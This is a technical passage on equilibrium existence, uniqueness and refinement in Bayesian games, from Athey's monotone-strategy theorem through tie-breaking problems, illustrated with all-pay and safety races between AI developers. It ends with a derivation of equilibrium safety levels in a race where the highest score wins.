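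Athey's proof depends on a simple way of writing down a monotone strategy. In an invented example, two developers compete in an all-pay race where each can spend 0, 0.24 or 0.48, and spending 0 means staying out. The higher spender wins, and a coin toss decides the winner if both spend the same positive amount. Each developer's capability x is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and winning is worth x to that developer.

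Two *jump points* describe a monotone strategy completely: the capability at which the developer starts spending 0.24, and the capability at which it moves up to 0.48. With jump points (0.4, 0.8), the developer spends nothing if its capability is below 0.4, 0.24 if it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and 0.48 if it is above 0.8. The spending level exactly at a jump point doesn't matter, because the developer has zero probability of having exactly that capability. A developer that skips the middle level has two equal jump points, and one that never spends 0.48 has its second jump point at 1.

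Suppose the rival's jump points are y₁ and y₂.

| Spending | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.24 | (y₁ + y₂)/2 |
| 0.48 | (1 + y₂)/2 |

Moving from 0 to 0.24 gains x(y₁ + y₂)/2 − 0.24, and moving from 0.24 to 0.48 gains x(1 − y₁)/2 − 0.24. Neither gain falls as x rises, so the race has single crossing. Setting the gains to zero gives the developer's best jump points,

x₁ = 0.48/(y₁ + y₂) and x₂ = 0.48/(1 − y₁),

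as long as x₁ is no larger than x₂ and both are at most 1. Against a rival with the list (0.5, 0.75), for instance, the best list is about (0.38, 0.96).

In a symmetric equilibrium the two lists are the same, and (0.4, 0.8) solves both equations. A developer with capability 0.6 then spends 0.24, wins 60% of the time and expects a net gain of 0.12. Spending 0.48 would raise its chance of winning to 90% but cut its expected gain to 0.06.

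### From jump points to an equilibrium

With more spending levels, the lists get longer, and solving the equations by hand soon becomes impractical. Athey proves that a solution exists without finding it. With three levels, the possible lists form the triangle 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, and with more levels they form a similar shape in more dimensions. The shape is always closed, bounded and *convex*, meaning that the average of any two possible lists is also a possible list.

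Given its rivals' lists, each type of a developer has at least one best action, because there are only finitely many actions. Single crossing then guarantees a monotone best reply, so at least one list is a best reply.

A player may have several best replies, and the proof needs them to form a convex set. Suppose (0.2, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8) are both best replies in a three-level race. Their average, (0.4, 0.6), assigns the middle level to types between 0.4 and 0.6, whereas the first list assigns them the high level and the second assigns them the low level. Single crossing ensures that the middle level is also best for these types. Type 0.3 chooses the middle level in the first list, so it finds that level at least as good as the low one. By single crossing, so does type 0.5. But the second list shows that the low level is best for type 0.5, so the middle level must be best for it too. Without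 single crossing, type 0.5 might like the two extremes equally and the middle less, and the averaged list would not be a best reply.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem completes the argument. It applies to a correspondence that maps each point of a closed, bounded and convex set to a non-empty convex subset of that set. If the correspondence also has a closed graph, some point belongs to its own subset. Here each point is a collection of lists, one per developer, and its subset contains the best replies to it. A closed graph means that when a sequence of collections and a sequence of best replies to them both converge, the limiting reply is a best reply to the limiting collection. This holds because no single type has positive probability, so a small shift in a rival's jump point changes payoffs only slightly. The fixed point is a collection of lists that are best replies to one another, which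 is an equilibrium.

The rule against types with positive probability has one exception. In games with finitely many actions, Athey allows such types at the bottom of the range if a player's lowest types, including some just above the bottom, all choose the lowest action. A race could therefore include a substantial chance that a developer has no relevant capability, provided that developers with only a little capability also stay out.

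For a continuum of spending levels, Athey solves the game on ever finer grids, with 10, 100, 1,000 and more equal steps. The game on each grid has a monotone equilibrium. By Helly's selection theorem, any sequence of nondecreasing functions within fixed bounds has a subsequence that converges to a nondecreasing function, so some subsequence of the equilibrium strategies has a limit. Strategies that are not monotone may have no limit. For example, a sequence of strategies that alternate between high and low spending on narrower and narrower bands of capability does not converge.

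If payoffs are continuous in everyone's actions, the limit is an equilibrium of the original game, because any deviation that improved a developer's payoff in the limit would also have improved it on a sufficiently fine grid. Noisy races with a bounded range of spending usually have continuous payoffs. When the highest score always wins, payoffs jump at ties, and showing that the limit is an equilibrium requires a further argument. Even then, the finite theorem applies if developers buy chips in whole units or set budgets in whole dollars.

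### Several choices and several kinds of capability

A developer may choose both compute and staff, given its algorithms and its access to chips, and jump points on a line cannot describe its strategy. David McAdams extended Athey's theorem to this case in 2003. In his setting, "higher" means at least as high in every respect. A developer with better algorithms and better chip access than another therefore chooses at least as much compute and at least as many staff. If one has better algorithms and the other has better chip access, the theorem doesn't determine which chooses more compute or staff.

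McAdams keeps single crossing between actions and types and adds *quasisupermodularity* among a player's own actions. With two yes-or-no choices, this means that a choice worth making alone is still worth making alongside the other. *Supermodularity*, a stronger property, requires each choice to be worth at least as much alongside the other as alone.

In an invented example, a developer gains 5 from a new data centre alone, 4 from a second research team alone and 6 from both. The team still adds 1 when the data centre is in place, and the data centre adds 2 when the team is in place, so the payoff is quasisupermodular. It is not supermodular, because each addition is worth less when the other is in place. Supermodularity is easier to use because averaging over rivals preserves it. Averaging can destroy quasisupermodularity, as it can single crossing, so the modeller has to check that the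 expected payoff is quasisupermodular.

McAdams's proof, like Athey's, relies on showing that best-reply sets are convex. Reny showed in 2011 that they need only be *contractible*, meaning that the set can shrink continuously to a single point while staying inside the original set. A plus sign, for example, is contractible but not convex.

In the simplest case, a player's type lies between 0 and 1. A strategy is a best reply if it gives a best action to almost every type, so joining part of one best reply to part of another produces another best reply. Let s be any monotone best reply, and let S be the largest one. A strategy that follows s for types below some cut-off and S for types above it is also monotone, because it switches from the smaller strategy to the larger. Lowering the cut-off gradually from 1 to 0 turns s into S, and every strategy along the way is a best reply. The set of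 monotone best replies can therefore be shrunk continuously to S. This allows equilibrium existence to be proved with a fixed-point theorem that Samuel Eilenberg and Deane Montgomery published in 1946, in place of the Kakutani theorem that Athey used.

Convexity fails in one of Reny's examples. In a race version, a developer can put one unit into compute, put one unit into staff, split one unit equally between them, or put a full unit into each. The fourth option ranks above the other three, which are not ranked against one another. A monotone strategy starts with one of the first three and switches to the fourth at some jump point. The possible strategies therefore form three line segments that meet where the developer always chooses the fourth option. Reny's method applies to this shape, but Kakutani's theorem and the one McAdams used do not apply directly.

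Reny's proof also separates two uses of single crossing. It plays no part in making best-reply sets contractible, and matters only as a way to show that monotone best replies exist. His theorem therefore has two main requirements when rivals use monotone strategies:

- each player has at least one monotone best reply, and
- taking the higher of two monotone best replies, type by type, gives another best reply.

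The second requirement always holds when an action is a single number. When an action has several components, the "higher" of two actions means the smallest available action that is at least as high as both in every component. Payoffs must still be continuous in actions, which is always true when there are finitely many actions.

The modeller can therefore order types in whatever way suits the problem, as in the relabelling examples in the previous section. Types also no longer need a joint density. Reny's conditions on the distribution allow two developers to always have identical capabilities, which Athey's rule out.

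If expected payoffs are smooth, a modeller can use a simpler derivative test, also due to Reny. The cross-derivative of a developer's expected payoff must be non-negative for each pair of its own actions, and for each action paired with each component of its type. The test assumes that types and actions have their usual order and that payoffs are continuous in everyone's actions.

### When the equilibrium is unique

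These existence theorems allow a game to have several equilibria. This makes it hard to predict what happens when the prize grows or another competitor enters, since developers might move from one equilibrium to another. Mason and Valentinyi (2007), in *The Existence and Uniqueness of Monotone Pure Strategy Equilibrium in Bayesian Games*, give a condition that guarantees exactly one equilibrium, which is pure and monotone.

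Their condition compares two numbers. The first, φ₁, is a minimum rate at which the gain from a higher action grows with the player's own type, per unit of action, whatever strategies its rivals use. The second, φ₂, limits how much a change in rivals' strategies can alter that gain. With finitely many actions, the distance between two sets of strategies is the largest difference between corresponding jump points. If rivals' jump points move by at most d, the gain may change by no more than φ₂d per unit of action. The equilibrium is unique if

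φ₂ < φ₁.

With two players and two actions, if one player's jump point moves by d, the other's gain changes by at most φ₂d, so the other's jump point has to move by at most (φ₂/φ₁)d to restore indifference. Each round of replies therefore brings different strategies closer together. Two different equilibria would have to stay the same distance apart, so there can be at most one.

The race with three spending levels doesn't meet the condition. If the rival always spends 0.48, a developer that spends 0.24 always loses. The gain from raising spending from 0 to 0.24 is then the same for every capability, so φ₁ is zero.

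The condition can hold in a noisy race where developers differ in their costs. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 1. Each developer's score is its spending, which has a fixed upper limit. Each has a private cost per unit of spending, drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to R. Let the type be minus this cost, so that φ₁ = 1. If a developer wins with probability P, the return on extra spending is mP(1 − P) per unit, where m is decisiveness. This return is highest, at m/4, when the two spend equally, and it approaches zero when one spends far more than the other.

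Moving the rival's strategy by d changes the probability that it spends above any given amount by at most d/R. As the rival's spending rises, the developer's return can go up by m/4 and then down by m/4, so its total movement is at most m/2. This gives φ₂ = m/(2R), and the equilibrium is unique if R > m/2. But a developer whose unit cost exceeds m/4 never spends anything, so this condition holds only when more than half of all types spend nothing. Athey's theorem guarantees that a monotone equilibrium exists for every finite m and every positive R, but when R ≤ m/2 there may be more than one.

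Correlation has two opposing effects on uniqueness. Mason and Valentinyi (2003), in *Independence and Heterogeneity in Games of Incomplete Information*, study many players who each choose whether to act. Types have a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ. Other players' choices can change the value of acting by at most k. The equilibrium is unique if k/(σ√(2π)) is smaller than both

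√(1 − ρ²)/ρ and √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)).

The first bound ensures that a higher type is always more willing to act, and the second ensures that there is only one possible threshold for acting. Correlation makes the first bound harder to meet and the second easier. Without correlation, σ has to exceed about 0.40k. The requirement falls to 0.23k at a correlation of 0.5 but rises to 0.82k at 0.9, so developers whose capabilities are highly correlated need much larger private differences.

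The 2007 result extends less easily to races in which the highest score wins. For auctions, Mason and Valentinyi allow only strategies whose slope lies between two positive bounds, an assumption they call awkward. *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium* (Su and Xu, 2026) proves both existence and uniqueness for payoffs that are strongly concave in a player's own action. The noisy race above does not meet this condition, because its cost is linear and a developer's chance of winning is convex in its spending when it is behind. A sufficiently convex cost would restore concavity. Su and Xu also bound how far the equilibrium can move when the distribution of types changes, which is useful when a modeller has only a rough estimate of F.

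### Equilibria that depend on implausible bids

A monotone equilibrium may include actions that no sensible developer would choose. He, Sun and Xu (2026) give a first-price auction as an example in *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection*. Bidder 1's value is between 0 and 5, bidder 2's is between 7 and 8, and bids are whole numbers. If bidder 1 always bids 5 and bidder 2 always bids 6, neither can gain by changing its bid. But bidder 1 bids 5 even when the object is worth almost nothing to it. That bid is *weakly dominated* by a bid of 0, which never does worse and sometimes does better. Bidding 5 does bidder 1 no harm only because it is certain to lose, but it forces bidder 2 to pay 6.

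An equilibrium is *admissible* if almost no type uses a weakly dominated action. Reny's method can sometimes show that one exists by limiting the search to a set of sensible strategies, such as never bidding above one's value. This works if each player has a monotone best reply within the set whenever their rivals stay within it. But He and colleagues construct a game that meets the conditions of Athey's, McAdams's and Reny's theorems and has a monotone equilibrium but no admissible one.

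In their game, two players each make two yes-or-no choices, so an action is a pair of numbers, each 0 or 1. Types are independent and uniform on [0, 1] and do not affect payoffs. Player 1's payoffs are as follows.

| Player 1's action | Player 2 plays (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 2 | −7 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 7 | −1/2 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

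If player 1 tosses a fair coin to choose between (0,1) and (1,0), its expected payoffs in the four columns are 1, 0, 1/4 and 0. This mixed strategy therefore weakly dominates both (0,0) and (1,1). Player 2's only undominated actions are (0,0) and (0,1). It prefers (0,1) if player 1's first choice is 0, and (0,0) if that choice is 1.

In the monotone equilibrium, player 1 chooses (0,0) for types below 0.8 and (1,1) for types above 0.8. Both of these actions are dominated. Player 2 chooses (0,0) for types below 0.875 and (0,1) for types above 0.875. Given the other player's rule, each player is indifferent between the two actions it uses.

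Removing dominated actions leaves player 1 with only (0,1) and (1,0). Neither is higher than the other, so a monotone strategy must assign the same one to every type. If player 1 always plays (0,1), player 2's best reply is (0,1), and player 1 then prefers (1,0). If player 1 always plays (1,0), player 2's best reply is (0,0), and player 1 then prefers (0,1). So there is no admissible monotone equilibrium. The game does have an admissible equilibrium that is not monotone, in which some of player 1's types choose (0,1) and others choose (1,0).

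The circle depends on each player having a pair of choices, but a related problem arises when each has a single choice. In another example by He and colleagues, two players choose between a low and a high action, and single crossing holds. In the only monotone equilibrium, player 2 switches actions at exactly 7/8, which makes every type of player 1 indifferent between the two actions. If player 2 occasionally makes mistakes, player 1's low types strictly prefer the high action and its high types strictly prefer the low one. An equilibrium is *perfect* if each action is still a best reply when rivals make some pattern of very rare mistakes that gives every action a positive probability. This game therefore has no perfect monotone equilibrium.

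Two stronger assumptions fix both failures. When rivals use monotone strategies, a player's expected payoff must have increasing differences between its actions and its type and be supermodular in its own actions. He and colleagues prove that a perfect monotone equilibrium then exists. With finitely many actions, such an equilibrium is also admissible. With infinitely many, each action the equilibrium uses is at least a limit of undominated actions. The general theorem still assumes continuous payoffs.

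When each player's action is one-dimensional, supermodularity holds automatically, so only increasing differences need to be checked. The safety race with the score as its action has increasing differences when capabilities are independent, so it has a monotone equilibrium without dominated actions on any finite grid of scores. The earlier variant, in which a winner succeeds with probability s², has single crossing but not increasing differences, so Athey's theorem gives it a monotone equilibrium on such a grid, but this stronger theorem does not apply.

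### The theorems side by side

All the theorems in the table assume that no single type has positive probability, apart from Athey's exception for the lowest types.

| Theorem | Main requirements | Equilibrium | Type of race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radner–Rosenthal, Milgrom–Weber | Finitely many actions, independent types, own type affects only own payoff | Pure | A few spending options and unrelated capabilities, without single crossing |
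| Athey, finite actions | One action and one type per player, a joint density, single crossing | Monotone | Spending or scores in steps, even if the highest always wins |
| Athey, continuum of actions | The same, plus continuous payoffs | Monotone | Noisy races |
| McAdams | Single crossing, own actions quasisupermodular | Monotone | Compute and staff that complement each other |
| Reny | Monotone best replies exist, and the higher of any two is also a best reply | Monotone in the chosen order | Types with an unusual order or no joint density |
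| Mason and Valentinyi | Own type matters more than changes in rivals' strategies | Unique and monotone | Noisy races with large private cost differences |
| He and colleagues | Increasing differences, own actions supermodular | Monotone and perfect | Safety races on a grid of scores, with independent capabilities |

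## Ties when the highest score takes everything

When the highest score always wins, a tiny increase in score can turn a certain loss into a certain win. Suppose a rival scores exactly 0.3 with probability 0.4. This score is an *atom*, a single action with positive probability. When the rival scores 0.3, a developer loses with 0.299 and wins with 0.301, and a coin toss decides the race if it also scores 0.3. The developer's chance of winning therefore rises by at least 0.4 over any range around 0.3, however narrow, so its payoff is discontinuous there.

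Payoffs jump only at atoms, but a modeller cannot rule them out in advance because they depend on the strategies the modeller is trying to find. Athey's theorem for a continuum of actions requires payoffs to be continuous whatever the developers do, so it does not cover these races. This gap matters because some games have a pure equilibrium on every finite grid of actions but none in the continuum.

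Olszewski and Siegel (2023), in *Equilibrium existence in games with ties*, give a simple example of a game with no equilibrium, which they credit to the economist Bernard Lebrun. Applied to a race, developer A is known to gain nothing from winning, while winning is worth v to developer B, with v uniform between 0 and 1. Spending is sunk, and a coin toss settles every tie, even if neither developer spends anything. If spending must be a multiple of 0.01, there is an equilibrium in which A spends nothing and B spends 0.01 when v exceeds 0.02 and nothing otherwise. As the steps shrink, so does B's spending, and in the limit neither developer spends anything and B wins only half the time. B would then gain by spending a little, but half of any amount it chose would also win. B therefore has no best reply when it can spend any amount, so that game has no equilibrium, pure or mixed.

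### From grids to a continuum

Athey repairs the argument for games in which the highest action wins. The proof has four steps, and the first two are the same as for continuous payoffs:

1. Find a monotone equilibrium on each of a series of ever finer grids.
2. Take the limit of these equilibria.
3. Show that no two developers share an atom in the limit.
4. Conclude that each developer's limit strategy is a best reply to the others.

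Step 1 requires single crossing on the grid. A grid limits developers to a few scores, so it creates ties that might not occur in the continuum, and these ties can destroy single crossing. Step 2 still requires monotone strategies within fixed bounds.

Step 3 is the main part of the argument. Suppose both developers use the same strategy in the all-pay race with uniform capabilities, and in the limit they spend exactly 0.1 whenever their capability is between 0.4 and 0.6. On a fine enough grid, nearly all of these types spend between 0.099 and 0.101. A developer near the bottom of this capability range spends no more than the rival types in it, so it beats at most about half of them. If it spent 0.003 more, it would beat nearly all of them. That would add about 0.1 to its chance of winning, which is worth 0.04 to a developer with capability 0.4. The grid strategy was therefore not a best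 reply, which contradicts step 1.

This reasoning fails if developers cannot go any higher. Suppose a shortage of chips caps spending at 0.3 in the same race. Developers with capability x below 0.6 then spend x²/2 as before, and all the others spend 0.3. The distribution of spending has an atom of probability 0.4 at the cap, which survives because no developer can spend more. These strategies form an equilibrium, but the modeller has to check that separately. Athey avoids the problem by assuming that no developer would want to win by taking the highest available action.

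The reasoning also fails if the developer that loses a near-tie is content to lose. This is true of developer A in Lebrun's example and of some developers in safety races with enmity below 1. For example, with enmity 0.5, a developer with a safety level of 0.2 gets 0.2 from winning and 0.4 from losing to a rival with a safety level of 0.8. The modeller therefore has to show that at least one of the developers sharing an atom would gain by moving above it.

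A grid equilibrium may not show whether a developer wants to win. A developer loses nothing by choosing a score that never wins on the grid, even if it would not want to win, but that score might win some ties in the limit. Athey handles this by requiring a small fraction of each player's lowest types to take the lowest action. Every higher action then wins sometimes, so players choose one only if they are willing to win with it. Athey then takes the fraction to zero.

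Step 4 still holds if only one developer has an atom at a given score. A strategy can have at most countably many atoms, so almost none of the rivals' types choose a score at which their payoff jumps.

Athey's result covers first-price races with affiliated private values and all-pay races with independent private values, under the same limits on risk-seeking as before. In both cases the bidders may differ from one another. But the result assumes that a loser's payoff does not depend on the winner's action, so it applies directly to a safety race only when enmity is 1. When enmity is below 1, the loser's payoff depends on how safe the winner's technology is, which the winner's score affects.

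### First-price races with correlated information

Reny and Zamir (2004), in *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Monotone Equilibria in Asymmetric First-Price Auctions*, study auctions in which bidders may differ, their signals are affiliated, and the object's value to one bidder may depend on what the others know. The corresponding AI race is a safety race with enmity 1 in which each developer has private evidence about how dangerous the technology is and would revise its own estimate if it saw a rival's evidence. Reny and Zamir show that, with three or more bidders, Athey's condition can fail in such an auction in exactly two ways.

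Their examples have three bidders with signals between 0 and 1. If bidder 1's signal is above 1/2, bidder 3's signal is twice as likely to be above 1/2 as below it. Otherwise the signals are unrelated.

Single crossing can fail between two bids that both lose money. In the first example, the object is worth 9 to bidder 1 if both rivals have high signals, 8 if only bidder 2 does, 2 if only bidder 3 does, and 1 if neither does. Each rival's bid rises with its signal, reaching 5 at a signal of 1/2 and 6 at a signal of 1. With a low signal, bidder 1 expects to lose 1 whether it bids 5 or 6. With a high signal, it expects to lose 2/3 by bidding 5 and 5/6 by bidding 6. A higher signal therefore makes bidder 1 prefer the lower bid, though it would do better to stay out with either signal.

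Ties at winning bids cause the other failure. In the second example, the object is worth 336 to bidder 1 if bidder 2's signal is high and nothing if it is low. Bidders 2 and 3 each bid 0 with a low signal and 120 with a high one. Bidder 1's expected payoffs are as follows.

| Bidder 1's signal | Bid of 0 | Bid of 120 | Bid of 167 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| High | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Bidder 1's best bid falls from 167 to 120 as its signal rises. A bid of 167 always wins an object worth 168 on average. A bid of 120 loses 6 on average if bidder 3 bids 0, and gains 6 on average if bidder 3 bids 120. The tie helps because it reduces bidder 1's chance of winning a worthless object from 1 to 1/2, but its chance of winning a valuable one only from 1/2 to 1/3. A high signal makes the tie, and therefore the gain, more likely.

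Reny and Zamir prove that a weaker condition always holds in these auctions. Suppose rivals use nondecreasing strategies and a bidder compares two bids, neither of which ties for the win with positive probability. If at some signal the higher bid is at least as good as the lower one and does not lose money on average, it is also at least as good at every higher signal. Likewise, if at some signal the lower bid is at least as good and does not lose money on average, it is also at least as good at every lower signal.

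This is enough for the grid argument if each bidder gets its own grid and no two grids share a bid except the option of staying out. If one bidder chooses among 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, for example, and another among 0.11, 0.21 and 0.31, they can never tie for the win. Because every bidder can stay out, no best reply loses money. A monotone equilibrium therefore exists on the grids, and Reny and Zamir show that its limit is an equilibrium of the original auction. Their theorem allows any number of bidders. Earlier results required two bidders, identical bidders, independent signals, or values that were purely private or purely common.

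The last part of the proof depends on how the auction settles ties. A bidder that raises its bid slightly wins whenever it would otherwise have tied. This includes ties with only one rival, which may indicate that the object is worth little. If the auction picks the winner of a tie at random with equal chances, the higher bid also wins ties with many rivals, where the object is worth more and the bidder previously had little chance. Reny and Zamir prove that this gain outweighs the loss from winning when the object is worth little.

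Under some tie-breaking rules, an equilibrium may have an atom, a single bid that bidders make with positive probability. In one example, two bidders have independent uniform signals, the object is worth the other bidder's signal, and ties go to the bidder who values it more, which is the one with the lower signal. In equilibrium, both always bid 1/2. A bidder with signal 0.5 expects to gain 0.125 from the tie. If it bid more, it would always win an object worth 1/2 on average and pay more than 1/2 for it. The atom survives because the tie rule uses both signals, while each bidder knows only its own.

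The theorem assumes that losers get a payoff of zero and that the winner's payment depends only on its own bid, so it does not cover all-pay races or safety races with enmity below 1. It also requires each bidder's signal to be a single number. In an example where bidders see two signals each, the only equilibrium is one in which a bidder cuts its bid from 3 to 1 as one of its signals rises. He and colleagues have since proved that perfect monotone equilibria exist in a class of games with affiliated types and discontinuous payoffs. They apply the result to first-price auctions, all-pay auctions and price competition.

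### Existence without single crossing

Three other approaches avoid single crossing, but they do not guarantee a monotone equilibrium.

Philip Reny introduced *better-reply security* in 1999. *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* (Reny, 2020) explains it along with later refinements. The condition applies to every sequence of strategies that converges to strategies that are not an equilibrium. Some player must have a strategy that earns more than the payoff that player was approaching along the sequence, even if the others then change their strategies slightly. The payoff being approached may differ from the payoff at the limit.

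Reny illustrates this with a first-price auction between two bidders whose values are uniform between 1 and 3. Suppose each bids 1 if its value is above 2, and slightly less than 1 otherwise. As the lower bid approaches 1, each bidder's expected payoff approaches 5/8. In the limit, both always bid 1, so every auction is a tie and the expected payoff drops to 1/2. A bidder that always bids 9/8 instead gets 7/8 on average, and it still gets at least 3/4 if its rival bids below 9/8 with probability 6/7 or more. Since 3/4 exceeds 5/8, the condition holds for this sequence.

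Better-reply security guarantees a pure equilibrium if strategy sets are compact and convex, payoffs are bounded, and each player's payoff is *quasiconcave* in its own strategy, meaning that a blend of two strategies never does worse than the worse of the two. With private information, modellers usually meet the quasiconcavity requirement by letting players randomise, so the equilibrium may be mixed.

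Instead of fixing the tie-breaking rule in advance, Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2002) look for strategies and a rule that together form an equilibrium. When players have private information, there may be no such rule that depends only on their actions. Jackson and Swinkels (1999), in *Existence of Equilibrium in Auctions and Discontinuous Bayesian Games*, let the rule also use private information that players report, and find an equilibrium in which they report it truthfully. They also show that ties never occur in equilibrium in a large class of private-value auctions. Outside that class, Reny and Zamir point out, the equilibrium may be mixed or non-monotone, and may disappear if a coin toss decides ties.

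Olszewski and Siegel use better-reply security to derive a condition that is easier to check. It applies to games with independent types in which payoffs jump only at ties. Suppose two developers in an all-pay race spend the same amount, and winning is worth 0.8 to one and 0.5 to the other. However the tie is settled, the winner gets at most 0.8. But each developer would expect to win if it spent slightly more and the other did not, and the two values add up to 1.3. Olszewski and Siegel call their condition *favourable tie-breaking*. It holds when the players' payoffs from breaking ties separately add up to more than any joint resolution could give them.

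When the condition holds, an equilibrium exists, though it may be in mixed strategies. The condition holds for a broad class of all-pay contests, including those in which a developer's payoff depends on its rivals' information and spending. The main restriction is that no developer can have a positive probability of finding the prize worthless, as A does in Lebrun's example.

### A safety race with public capabilities

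Ties are unavoidable in the safety race when every team knows every team's capability. For two teams, a leader and a laggard, whose capabilities differ by D, where D is less than enmity, e, Armstrong and colleagues give the leader a safety level of D/e and say that it always wins. That result depends on the laggard's safety level and a rule for ties, which they do not give. The derivation below, which is not in their paper, supplies both.

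Let the leader's safety level be s and the laggard's t. The leader has the higher score if s is less than t + D, and the scores tie if s = t + D. Suppose that ties go to the leader. In a pure equilibrium:

- The laggard cannot win, because the leader would gain by lowering its safety level to t + D and taking the tie.
- The leader cannot win with a strictly higher score, because it would gain by being a little safer. If it is already fully safe, the laggard would gain by overtaking it, since winning would give the laggard almost 1 − D and losing gives it only 1 − e.

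The scores must therefore tie exactly. The laggard gets (1 − e)s by losing. It could overtake the leader by choosing a safety level just below s − D, which would also be its payoff. It stays behind if

(1 − e)s ≥ s − D, or s ≤ D/e.

At s = D/e, the laggard's safety level is D/e − D = (1 − e)D/e, and the laggard is indifferent between losing and overtaking.

But the conditions so far allow an equilibrium with the leader at any safety level from D to D/e and the laggard lower by D. A leader below D could always be safer and still win, because the laggard's safety level cannot be negative. The table shows four cases with D = 0.2 and e = 0.5.

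| Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Laggard's payoff from losing | Laggard's payoff from just overtaking | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | Not possible | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | Almost 0.1 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.20 | Almost 0.2 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 | Almost 0.3 | No |

In the first two rows, the laggard forces the leader to take more risk by staying so close behind that the leader would lose if it were any safer. The laggard would be worse off winning than losing, so its strategy makes sense only because it is certain to lose, like the pointless bid of 5 in the auction that He and colleagues use to illustrate weak dominance.

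Weak dominance excludes these cases. For example, a laggard safety level of 0.1 is weakly dominated by 0.15. If the leader's level is at most 0.3, the laggard loses either way. If it is between 0.3 and 0.35, the laggard gets 0.1 by winning with the lower level and more than 0.15 by losing with the higher one. Above 0.35, the laggard wins with either, and the higher level is safer. The same reasoning applies to every laggard level up to and including 0.2, so the equilibrium with D/e also uses a dominated action. But levels just above 0.2 are undominated, so 0.2 is a limit of undominated actions. If the modeller accepts such limits, as He and colleagues do for games with infinitely many actions, only the equilibrium with D/e remains.

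The predicted risk depends on the choice of equilibrium. If capabilities are uniform between 0 and 0.5, the gap D averages 1/6. With enmity e at 0.5, the formula that Armstrong and colleagues derive from D/e gives a disaster probability of 2/3. If the leader always chose D, the probability would be 5/6. When e is 1, D/e equals D, so the difference disappears.

If a coin toss decides ties, the race has no pure equilibrium when D is less than e. Suppose the laggard chooses 0.2 in the example. If the leader chooses 0.4, it wins half the time and its expected payoff is 0.25. If it chooses 0.39, it wins for certain and gets 0.39, and at 0.399 it gets 0.399. The leader always gains by moving closer to 0.4, but its expected payoff drops if it gets there, so it has no best reply. Any tie rule under which the leader might not win has the same effect. Giving the leader every tie works, but it requires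 someone to know which team is more capable. That is not a problem here, but it would be if capabilities were private.

The prediction still holds when a coin toss breaks ties, if the laggard randomises. Suppose the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the laggard picks one at random between 0.2 and 0.3. The leader then wins with certainty and gets a payoff of 0.4. If it chose 0.41, it would lose a tenth of the time and its expected payoff would be only about 0.38. Higher levels would be worse still. The laggard gets 0.2 from losing and cannot do better by winning. The leader's safety level is the same as under the favourable tie rule, but the equilibrium is no longer pure.

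An all-pay race with public capabilities has no pure equilibrium under any tie rule. A developer that expects to lose saves money by spending nothing. Its rival can then win by spending almost nothing, so competing becomes worthwhile for the first developer. But in the safety race, a losing team is no worse off for having a high score, so it can stay just behind the leader.

In *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, Betto and Thomas (2023) prove that a broad class of two-player all-pay auctions under complete information has exactly one equilibrium, which is in mixed strategies. Suppose winning is worth 0.8 to the leader and 0.5 to the laggard. The leader picks its spending uniformly between 0 and 0.5, so the laggard's expected payoff is zero whatever it spends in that range. The laggard spends nothing with probability 0.375 and otherwise also picks uniformly between 0 and 0.5. The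 leader's expected payoff is 0.3, and it wins about 69% of the time. Betto and Thomas note that the corresponding equilibrium is in pure strategies when players have private information.

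## Safety races in which the highest score wins

The safety race has a pure equilibrium under any tie rule when capabilities are private, but when they are public and close together, it has one only if ties favour the more capable team. Armstrong and colleagues derive a short formula for the equilibrium in the private case, with n teams whose capabilities are independent and uniform between 0 and µ. Here µ measures how much capability matters compared with precaution. Going from no safety to full safety lowers a team's score by one point, so at µ = 4 the gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams is four times the most a team can gain by reducing safety.

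Suppose that every team uses the same rule s(x), and that scores rise with capability. The most capable team then wins, and a team with capability x wins with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. If it cuts its safety by a small amount ε, there are two effects:

- It loses ε in every case where it would have won anyway, an expected cost of ε(x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹.
- It overtakes rivals that were just ahead. Scores rise by 1 − s′(x) for each unit of capability, so the team now beats rivals up to ε/(1 − s′(x)) more capable than itself. Its chance of winning rises by ε(n − 1)xⁿ⁻² / ((1 − s′(x))µⁿ⁻¹).

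Each extra win is worth e·s(x), because the team gets s(x) instead of the (1 − e)·s(x) it would get from the success of an equally safe rival. At the best safety level the cost equals the benefit, so

(1 − s′(x)) · x = (n − 1) · e · s(x).

A safety level proportional to capability solves this equation:

s(x) = x / (en − e + 1),

until it reaches 1, where it stays for all higher capabilities. With two teams, enmity 1 and µ = 1, each team's safety level is half its capability, as in the first-price auction. A team with capability 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4. It would choose 0.53 if enmity were 0.5, and 0.16 if it had four rivals instead of one.

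### Completing the proof

This derivation assumes that scores rise with capability, and it compares each safety level only with its neighbours. Armstrong and colleagues say in a footnote that it "makes no sense" for a more capable team to win less often, but this does not establish the assumption. A more capable team can match a weaker team's score while being safer, so extra capability cannot make it worse off. However, it might use its advantage to be so safe that it wins less often.

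Increasing differences in the score fill both gaps. They already make the score monotone wherever a team has a chance of winning. The rest of the proof, which is not in the paper, takes a few lines and works for any distribution F with a density. Let G(x) = F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ be the probability that every rival is less capable than x, and let g be its density. A team with capability x that chooses the score meant for capability z expects

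(x − k(z)) · G(z) + (1 − e) · (the average of s(y) over cases where the best rival's capability y exceeds z, with other cases counted as zero).

The first-order condition says that a team with capability z gains nothing from a slight change in this score. For a team with capability x, the only difference is that its safety level is higher by x − z, so its payoff changes at the rate

(x − z) · g(z).

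This is positive when z is below x and negative when z is above x, so the team gains by raising its score up to k(x) and loses by raising it further. Scores above everyone else's only waste safety, and scores below everyone else's never win, so k(x) is a best reply among all scores.

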